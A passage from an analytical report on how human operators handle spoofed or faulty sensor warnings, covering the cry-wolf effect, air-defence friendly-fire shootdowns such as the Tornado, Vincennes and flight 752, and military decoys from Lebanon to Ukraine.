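The warning seems to have halved errors among pilots under attack and to have caused errors among pilots whose instruments were accurate. Across all 21 pilots, six turned too early with a warning and six without, so the warning made no difference overall. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the groups were so small that two pilots deciding differently would have changed the results.

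Gontar and colleagues found a significant difference between the attacked and unattacked groups, but their test treated each pilot's two flights as if different people had flown them, so the result is weaker than it looks. The groups are also hard to compare because the attacked pilots averaged about 6,060 flight hours and the unattacked pilots 950. This gap in experience does not affect the comparison between flights with and without a warning, since the same pilots flew both. However, the attacked pilots saw the same swinging needle on both flights, and some may have recognised it the second time.

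A false warning may do harm by drawing pilots' eyes away from the basic flying instruments, such as those for speed and height. Eye tracking showed that pilots with a genuine signal spent about 60% of their looking time on these instruments when they had no warning, but 39% after a false one, as they searched elsewhere for signs of an attack. They also rated their workload at 37 out of 100 after the false warning, compared with 24 without it. Pilots who were attacked without a warning reported the highest workload, 49, compared with 42 for attacked pilots whom the controller had warned.

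Even the correct warning was partly misleading, because it referred to the aircraft's systems when the simulated attacker had manipulated a beacon on the ground. A pilot who took it literally might have suspected the flight computer and still trusted the needle. The pilots later said they would have liked to know which components the attack affected and what the consequences might be.

### The cry-wolf effect

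People in these experiments saw at most a few false warnings, or had just started working with the system. Operators who use a detector for months learn how often it is wrong. They may begin to respond late, as the airline crews did to terrain warnings, or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) tested how 138 students responded to alarms while working on other tasks. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to roughly a quarter of alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

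Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, works badly when a person cannot tell which alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms misses three-quarters of the real emergencies and still wastes effort on false ones. Matching reduces accuracy even with a fairly good alarm. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who always responds is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

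Ignoring alarms can also immediately improve an operator's performance on other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less and did the flying task better. A pilot in that position has good reason to feel that ignoring the alert works, even though it risks missing a true one.

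People are much less likely to ignore unreliable alarms when they can check whether an alarm is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants and alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants ignored many of them. When they could compare the alarm with other data, they ignored far fewer. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but giving participants another task at the same time changed how they responded.

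Air traffic controllers also cope well with false alerts at work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from live operations about aircraft on conflicting paths, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. The false alerts probably did little harm because controllers could see the aircraft on radar and did not depend on alerts to notice a conflict.

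People who cannot check an alarm may rely on habit. *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones* (Alhaddad, 2021) describes an experiment in which 50 volunteers, most with no drone experience, flew a simulated drone carrying an organ to a hospital in Tallinn. A forged message warned them that an aircraft was approaching and told them to land immediately. Of the 41 people in the final analysis, 20 landed early and 21 flew on.

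Flying experience did not predict who landed, but nationality did. All 17 Estonians landed, compared with three of the 24 people from other countries. Skill in recognising forged messages is unlikely to explain that difference. The danger was not real, but those who flew on may have been thinking of the patient rather than doubting the warning. Alhaddad also excluded eight people who had found the scenario unrealistic, all of whom had flown on, so the nearly even split between landing and flying on understates how many ignored the message. Because every message was forged, the experiment cannot show whether those who flew on would have obeyed a real one.

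### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An adversary who knows about the cry-wolf effect can repeatedly trigger a spoofing detector without doing anything harmful until operators stop taking it seriously, then carry out the real deception. Axelsson noted that security specialists consider daytime the best time to defeat an electronic burglar alarm, because guards are used to false alarms then.

An attacker can use false alarms to get operators to switch off the one warning that would have exposed a later deception. False collision alerts also led pilots to switch off their warning system, but in that case the loss of the system was itself the harm.

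As a rough estimate of what an attacker might gain, suppose that drone operators at first check every alert and recognise 78% of real attacks. The attacker then provokes three false alerts for every real one, and the operators behave like most of Bliss's students, checking only a quarter of the alerts. They now catch about 20% of real attacks (0.25 × 0.78), even though they are as good as before at comparing the camera with the map. This is probably too pessimistic for a crew with a quick and reliable check, given what Manzey and colleagues found. It is more plausible for a crew with several other jobs, and the attacker can choose to provoke the false alerts at busy times.

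The attacker can also gain from false alerts even if every operator remains conscientious. Each alert takes time to check, and an operator checking one drone is not watching the others. If the alerts become a nuisance, the organisation may make the detector less sensitive. On a ship, that would make slow drift more likely to go undetected.

No experiment described here included an opponent who provoked alarms before a real attack, so the size of the effect is unknown. An attacker who tried this would risk being noticed, because a sudden run of alerts in one place might make a crew suspicious. The false collision alerts near Washington stood out partly because so many crews received them within three hours. Alarms spread over weeks would look more like the product of a badly adjusted detector.

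## Air defence crews who misidentified aircraft

A navigator who doubts the ship's position can often slow down while checking it, but an air defence crew that doubts its radar may have a minute or less to act before a real missile arrives. Air defence cases therefore test the last step of the chain, taking the right action in time. The best-documented cases are those in which crews shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. No enemy deceived any of these crews, but each had to decide whether to believe a screen, as they would if an enemy sent false signals.

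### How a radar echo becomes a target

An air defence computer joins successive radar echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, height, speed and heading. It then labels the track, for example as a friendly aircraft, an unknown object or a particular type of missile. The operator sees a symbol for the label and can usually call up the track's data.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) gives the most direct evidence of identity. The battery or ship transmits a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used several kinds of code, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft will also seem not to reply if its equipment has failed or the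 battery has not loaded the right codes.

Suppose 4,000 friendly flights take place for every enemy missile, roughly the ratio in Iraq in 2003, and IFF fails on 1% of them (an invented figure). A battery would then meet 40 friendly aircraft that give no IFF reply for each missile, so it needs other evidence. The crew can check an object's location and its flight profile, meaning its speed, its height and whether it is climbing or diving. Planners give returning military aircraft set routes, heights and speeds, and airliners follow published corridors, so an object that keeps to one of these is probably harmless. Data links can add what other radars have detected.

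The crew's role in the decision to fire depends on the weapon's settings. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system on and off since the late 1970s, described its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode a human must authorise each shot (in the loop), while in automatic mode a human can only stop one (on the loop). These are adjacent steps on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco used in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005).

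Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where, as Hawley pointed out, the computer is far more likely to misidentify objects. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed this policy after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step of the response.

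### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to a base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery shot it down at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

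The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed a Tornado descending to land as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters. The object seemed to be coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado had met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles in use around the world. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was likely to have.

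IFF failed on both sides. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery could query Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which might have given it another way to recognise the aircraft.

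The crew checked for an IFF reply before firing, but this added little because Patriot's computer had already used the lack of a reply as one criterion for labelling the object a missile. The battery also could not easily consult anyone else. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concluded that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

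Sources disagree on how long the crew had. The RAF board put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had designed Patriot for its users, put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different intervals. The board's is better supported, because the board reconstructed this engagement in detail, while Hawley mentioned his figure in passing when discussing ballistic missiles.

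The board believed that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have changed its label as the Tornado's flight path changed, exposing the mistake without the crew having to investigate. But a crew who think a missile is heading for them cannot know that waiting is safe. The Army had trained this crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

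US Central Command blamed the aircraft's failed IFF for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board also cleared the crew of breaking the rules, but counted the aircraft's IFF as only one of eight contributory factors. Most of the others concerned decisions made long before the incident about software, firing rules, training and flight routes.

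### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

In April, a Patriot battery under this arrangement shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley traced the shootdown to electromagnetic interference between radars, which produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it in the rush. As the Patriot missile neared the supposed target, it searched with its own radar seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the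 F/A-18.

The crew that shot down the Tornado meant to fire but was wrong about the target, whereas the officer in the F/A-18 case, on Hawley's account, had not yet decided to fire. Commanders had added a human decision to prevent another accident, but they had attached it to an order that sounded like a preparation. With such an order, an operator can authorize the system to fire while believing that the final decision is still to come.

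Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account. According to a 2004 Washington Post article kept in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's own 2007 review had also described the jet as misclassified. The difference matters because a working IFF reply might have saved the aircraft if the crews were tracking it, but would not have been attached to the track of an object that did not exist. The public evidence does not settle which happened. In either case, agreement between the three posts is reassuring only if they did not all get the track from the same source.

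An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because, in its view, there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight. The evidence may have been there, but the officer would have had to notice an unintended launch, work out that the target was false and stop the missile, all while it was in flight.

### What the Army's 18% measures

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the main combat phase of the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. Hawley reported that this rate led Michael Vane, the general in charge of Army air defence, to ask for a study of the human errors involved. Vane described the operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

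The 18% is not the chance that a crew will misidentify an aircraft. It is the share of shots that hit the wrong target, and it depends heavily on how many enemy missiles there were to shoot at. Measured against the 41,000 coalition sorties of the same period, Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,500 flights:

2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

By that measure, false alarms were extremely rare, and Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Friendly fire was still common among its shots because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights. With only nine missiles to engage, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than one aircraft in about 450,000 flights to keep friendly fire to 1% of its shots.

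These figures are rough because some flights never came within a battery's view, while several batteries may have tracked the same flight many times. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, thought Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown. Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if future wars were just like this one, friendly fire could plausibly make up anywhere from about 2% to 52% of engagements in the long run.

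The board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq, where almost everything in the sky was friendly.

### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served military aircraft. About seven minutes into the flight, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter.

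The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air defence system, which recorded what its sensors measured. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed the airliner climbing continuously from take-off, inside a commercial air corridor and answering IFF with a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. It was still climbing when the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. People nevertheless often cite the case as one in which a computer misled its operators.

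The recordings show that the system had measured the height correctly and that the right figure was available in the ship's combat information centre, which rules out the simplest version of the claim. The investigators attributed the false reports to stress and to what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information to the story they already believe. The life-support students who remembered normal readings they had never seen made the same kind of mistake, although they were not under fire.

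The misidentification began when an operator reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The recordings contained no such reply from the airliner. The investigators thought that the operator had probably left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a genuine reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member looked for the flight in a list of airline schedules and missed it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late.

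The system's design was partly to blame, though. The large screens did not show height, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The system had also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and the old number then belonged to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Later analysts suggested that this caused confusion, because anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data on the wrong aircraft. That would explain the reports of a descent without anyone having imagined it, but there is no proof that anyone made this mistake.

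An officer told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, much longer than the Tornado's attackers had, but was also directing a gun battle during that time. Radio warnings to the aircraft brought no reply. The frigate USS Sides was nearby and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain had much the same radar evidence but judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The Sides was not in a gun battle and had received no report of its own of an F-14's code.

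### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misinterpreted accurate sensor data, the crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 had false information from the start. On January 8, 2020, the airliner took off from Tehran a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. An Iranian air defence unit, on alert for an American response, hit it with a missile, killing all 176 people on board.

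Iran's civil aviation investigators found that the air defence unit had moved a short distance earlier that night and that its crew had failed to realign its radar with north, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving the airport therefore appeared on the operator's screen to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report it to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules barred him from firing without approval, but he fired less than a minute after first trying to report the aircraft, and again about half a minute later.

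Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said soon afterwards that the operator had ten seconds to decide. As with the Tornado, the length of the decision depends on when one starts counting.

The misalignment is the closest thing to spoofing in these cases. The radar worked normally and showed a sharp, steady track, but every bearing was wrong by the same amount. The track itself did not reveal the error, but the operator could have found it by comparing the screen with something outside the radar, such as a known landmark, the command centre's picture or the departures from an airport that was still open. The false bearing also did not hide the aircraft's height, and an aircraft climbing at the speed of an airliner was a poor match for a cruise missile.

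The official account warrants some caution because it comes from a state investigating its own armed forces. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but sharply criticised Iran for blaming a few low-ranking people and leaving much unexplained. This criticism weakens confidence in the details of what the operator knew, though the team did not offer a better-supported explanation of the false picture.

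### USS Gettysburg

Another US Navy cruiser made a similar mistake 36 years after the Vincennes. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on December 22, 2024, USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when its crew fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the area. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

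The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times (2025) reported that the cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they labelled the two jets "unknown". Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship's IFF had also failed repeatedly for weeks, but that the people on watch did not know it was failing at the time. Operators who don't know that IFF is broken may take an aircraft's lack of response as a sign that it is hostile, rather than disregard it.

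The crew's other sources of information were weak at the time. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An airborne radar aircraft was having equipment trouble. But The Washington Times (2025) quoted the investigators as finding "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The equipment problems made the mistake easier to make, but the investigators thought the captain could still have avoided it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports their conclusion that the decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available.

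Some people recognised the mistake before anyone with the power to stop the shooting acted on it. TWZ reported that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the Navy criticised a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. Elsewhere in the carrier's group, a military lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had earlier shown a missile. Then someone pleaded over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reported that the officer in charge of the group's watch still gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes.

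The crew faced a real threat, which helps explain the error. The Houthis had attacked Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and sailors sometimes had only seconds to decide how to respond to their missiles, according to Fortune (2024). That night, the Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, so its crew had little practice tracking the group's aircraft.

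Its captain was surprised earlier in the evening when commanders reassigned jets from the air strikes to hunt drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to raise concerns, Air Force Times reported. The reassignment contributed to the confusion. A person can see that a situation is becoming dangerous and still misidentify an aircraft.

### Comparing the shootdowns

The cases differ in what was wrong with the data and in what the crews could have checked.

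| Aircraft lost | Were the data wrong? | Did another source contradict them? | Time to decide | Did anyone object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes: the computer labelled it a missile and IFF was silent | Not at the battery, which lacked a direct link to headquarters | About one minute, or under ten seconds | No objection on record |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes: either a track of nothing or a mislabelled jet | The Army board thought so; Hawley disagreed with its judgement | No public figure | No objection on record |
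| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Mostly not: height was right, but the crew linked another aircraft's IFF code to it | Yes, on the ship's own displays | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Yes, one officer suggested a commercial flight |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Yes: the bearing was more than 100 degrees off | Yes, but the operator could not reach the command centre | Under a minute, or ten seconds | No objection on record |
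| Super Hornet, 2024 | Partly: IFF and the data link were unreliable | Yes, several pieces of information | No public figure | Yes, but the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire |

Lack of time does not fully explain these errors. The crew of the Vincennes had the longest known decision time and the best data, but they misread several sources that could have changed their decision and got the aircraft's height wrong. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check such a source, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had few of them.

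The objections also had little effect. On the Vincennes, the captain heard that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but other reports sounded more definite, and he had no quick way to tell which were better founded. A busy commander can easily acknowledge a vague doubt and then set it aside. A specific report, such as "It is at 12,000 feet and climbing", would have been harder to reconcile with an attack than "possibly commercial".

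These cases cannot show how often crews make such mistakes, because correct decisions to hold fire are seldom reported. The captain of USS Sides judged flight 655 correctly, but this became public only because a nearby ship fired. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not shoot, which became known only because the ship had just hit another jet.

On December 4, 2026, the US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The mistake was therefore not made by an air defence crew, and Central Command has given only a brief statement of the cause. A US official said near-misses between American forces had been common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down, according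 to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*.

Crews in these cases fired at friendly aircraft because of broken transponders, a radar that nobody had realigned and a code from the wrong aircraft. This suggests that an enemy who wanted the same result would not need a perfect forgery, and could wait until the crew was already expecting an attack. However, the enemy would have to get false data past several sensors at the right time. Here that happened by accident, and only because there were so many flights in which it could. Physical decoys pose a different problem, because the sensor reports them accurately.

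### Would better crews have held fire?

Some of the people who studied these events most closely concluded that crews need more control. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement in Patriot. Hawley reported that the Army's own board of inquiry judged the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The board criticised "rote drills" that taught crews to carry out a procedure quickly but not to judge whether the computer was right. The Army had reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews after the 1991 war.

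The shootdowns may understate what human operators can do. A crew that knew Iraq's weapons, had practised with false alarms and understood how the computer classified targets might well have doubted that the Tornado was a missile. Hawley noted that inexperienced soldiers often filled the key posts, so the Patriot cases show how crews performed when the Army had prepared them badly.

Giving crews more authority looks less promising by itself. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both had the power to hold fire and a room full of people to advise them. The crew that shot down the Tornado could also have chosen not to fire. They lacked a reason to doubt the label, and more control over the launcher would not have given them one. More control can also do harm when many missiles arrive together. Hawley warned that operators who try to supervise each engagement too closely may be unable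 to keep up.

There is less evidence on how much crew skill helps. The Army later tested new Patriot software and a larger command post that was meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reported that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The unit had not reached its training goals beforehand, so the test showed that new equipment and more people were not enough, but not how a highly skilled crew would have done. Hawley became more pessimistic, and by 2017 he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably, though he still wanted expert crews.

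After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that phase of the war, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Permission to fire would often have come too late to intercept them.

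## Decoys and altered images

An opponent who uses decoys has studied what operators look for, whereas no enemy arranged the shootdowns in which air defence crews mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Comparing instruments often does not help operators identify a decoy, because all the instruments are accurately detecting the same dummy.

### Decoy drones in Lebanon and Iraq

When Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on June 9, 1982, it used decoys to get the Syrian crews to fire first. According to The National Interest's *How Israeli F-15s and F-16s Decimated the Syrian Air Force 88-13*, the Israelis had already located the batteries and learned their radar frequencies. They launched many drones to imitate a large raid. Once the Syrian crews began engaging the drones, Israel fired missiles at the batteries, including some that home in on radar transmissions.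 Within ten minutes, ten batteries were out of action because they had been hit or had fired every missile they had ready. The first piloted bombers arrived four minutes later.

The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* puts the final toll at 15 of 19 batteries within two hours, but notes that details of the operation remain classified. The National Interest's account is a magazine article rather than an official history. Neither article gives the number of missiles the Syrians fired at drones, and the figure of ten batteries includes both those that Israel hit and those that had run out of missiles.

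The Syrian crews' decision to fire was reasonable given what their radars showed. If the echoes had come from bombers, a crew that held fire to study them would have been in great danger. Doubt alone would not have protected a crew from the deception either, because studying an echo requires keeping the radar on, and the radar's transmissions guide the attacker's missiles. A crew that became suspicious after ten minutes would have realised too late to avoid the harm.

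At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force made decoys from 44 BQM-74C target drones, which the US Navy had used to simulate aircraft and cruise missiles. According to dstorm.eu, an unofficial history site, the launch teams sent 37 of them towards Iraqi-held areas as a diversion for the second wave of attacks. Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group of three, and the rest reached their target areas.

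The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C* credits the drones with fooling Iraqi air defences and significantly reducing American and allied losses. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog about weapons policy, says the ruse "worked perfectly". Neither source counts the missiles fired at the drones. Stealth aircraft and cruise missiles attacked on the same night, so it is hard to tell how many losses the decoys prevented. The interception is the most specific evidence of how Iraqi operators responded, but it covers only three drones.

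### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

The 1999 Kosovo war is much better documented, though what the records mean has long been disputed. NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, and pilots looking for tanks mostly stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The Yugoslav army put out dummy tanks made of wood and plastic sheeting. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that observers found pans of water inside some of them, which warmed in the sun and imitated a real tank's heat.

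After the war, several groups published very different figures for the damage.

| Who counted | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO strike assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, from a survey of strike sites, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

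These rows measure different things. NATO counted successful strikes, whether or not they destroyed the vehicle. The Yugoslav army stated its losses, and Newsweek's figures came from a team that looked for wrecks on the ground. According to the journalist Mary Dejevsky in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (2000), the team's report listed only 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 NATO had confirmed at the end of the war.

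NATO's assessors examined nearly 2,000 reports of hits on vehicles and guns, and identified 25 strikes on decoys. Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, defended the assessment in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). She compared the 25 with 1,102 validated strikes, which makes decoys about 2% of the total.

That percentage is probably too low. The Independent broke down the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The assessors found 26 wrecks, confirmed 67 more hits from other sources, and discarded 19 reports as duplicates. They identified nine decoys and could not confirm the remaining 60 strikes. Known decoys made up 5% of the reports. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%, although many of those bombs may have missed.

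Some of the validated strikes may also have hit decoys. According to *Disjointed War*, a RAND study, NATO counted a strike as successful if a pilot had attacked what appeared to be a valid target and at least two sources supported this. The pilot's report could be one source and the cockpit video another. If both recorded the same convincing dummy, both would support the strike, just as two GPS receivers give the same wrong position when they pick up the same false signal.

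RAND's *Disjointed War* concluded that the damage to Yugoslav forces was relatively modest. One survey team visited almost every reported strike site but found few wrecks and no drag marks to suggest that any had been hauled away. RAND also thought that Yugoslavia had too few heavy transporters to remove many. Grant, however, had written in reply to Newsweek that the Yugoslavs deployed about a hundred transporters and that the survey began only in July, after they had withdrawn. RAND's conclusion is more convincing for destroyed tanks than for damaged ones, which crews could have repaired or driven away. But a shortage of wrecks does not prove that pilots bombed decoys, so the number of decoys they hit remains unknown.

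Pilots who bombed decoys were not necessarily fooled by them. Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft, wrote in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that decoys were difficult to distinguish from real targets at medium altitude, so crews often struck anything they found. If the target disappeared when a bomb hit it, it had probably been a decoy. Suppose that one apparent tank in five is real and that every bomb hits. A pilot who attacks all five uses five bombs to destroy one tank, which may be worthwhile when bombs are plentiful and tanks are hard to find.

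A pilot who reasons this way uses a bomb on the decoy without being fooled by it, so the decoy partly serves its purpose even though nobody fully believes it is real. Haun acknowledged that wasting bombs this way matters more if an air force relies on a small stock of expensive guided weapons.

One of his own mistakes came from signs that were genuine but out of date. On May 12, 1999, he saw tracks from heavy vehicles leading from military earthworks to a long metal barn, in an area where intelligence had reported tanks. He bombed the barn, and the yellowish-green smoke that rose from it looked much like what other pilots had seen the day before when they attacked a building full of military vehicles. For more than a decade he believed he had destroyed tanks. When he visited the farm in 2010, the family told him the tanks had left the day before the strike and that they had moved 60 sheep,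 a tractor and a car into the barn. No decoy was involved, but an enemy could create the same signs on purpose.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides have used decoys in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships, which fired the missiles. The drone operators presumably had a clear picture but mistook the copies for real launchers.

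The count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making the decoys look successful. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed hitting more of the launchers than the United States had sent. Strikes on decoys could explain that claim, but so could ordinary wartime exaggeration.

Russia has sent cheap unarmed drones alongside armed ones to make Ukrainian air defences use up ammunition. The crews face much the same choice as the Syrians did in 1982, since ignoring a drone is safe only if it is unarmed. Tallies of drones shot down do not show whether a crew mistook a decoy for an armed drone or suspected a decoy and fired anyway.

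### Missile warnings that people rejected

People have rejected false warnings when the stakes were much higher. On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack caused the error, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents. A 1981 report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, also found that test data had entered the live warning system by mistake.

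Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, after satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says NORAD recognised the error in only three minutes. The two times may refer to different decisions.

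NORAD's computers raised two more false alerts on June 3 and 6, 1980, supposedly because a 46-cent chip had failed. The crew of an airborne command post taxied it into position for an emergency take-off. The military then suspended the alert because its missile warning sensors showed nothing unusual, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

In both years, the fault was in the computers that processed or displayed the warnings. The sensors still worked, so officers could check the screen against the satellites and other sensors that were supposed to have detected the missiles. Stanislav Petrov had less to check against in 1983, because the false warning came from the satellites themselves. He judged it false because he thought an attack with only five missiles was implausible.

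The officers also had time to spend a few minutes checking and still respond, because a missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Even before anyone looked at the evidence, a malfunction was more likely than an attack, since computers fail often and nobody had ever launched a nuclear missile attack. The Syrian crews in 1982, by contrast, were in a war and had good reason to expect aircraft.

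All three warnings came from malfunctions, so nobody had tried to make the other sensors agree with the false data. These cases are good evidence that people can reject a frightening warning when they have a reliable way to check it, but not that people can detect a planned deception.

### How well people recognise synthetic images

An adversary can now also fool an analyst without building a physical decoy, by using software to generate a realistic image of a place or object that does not exist or to alter a genuine image. Most research on whether people can spot such images has used images of faces.

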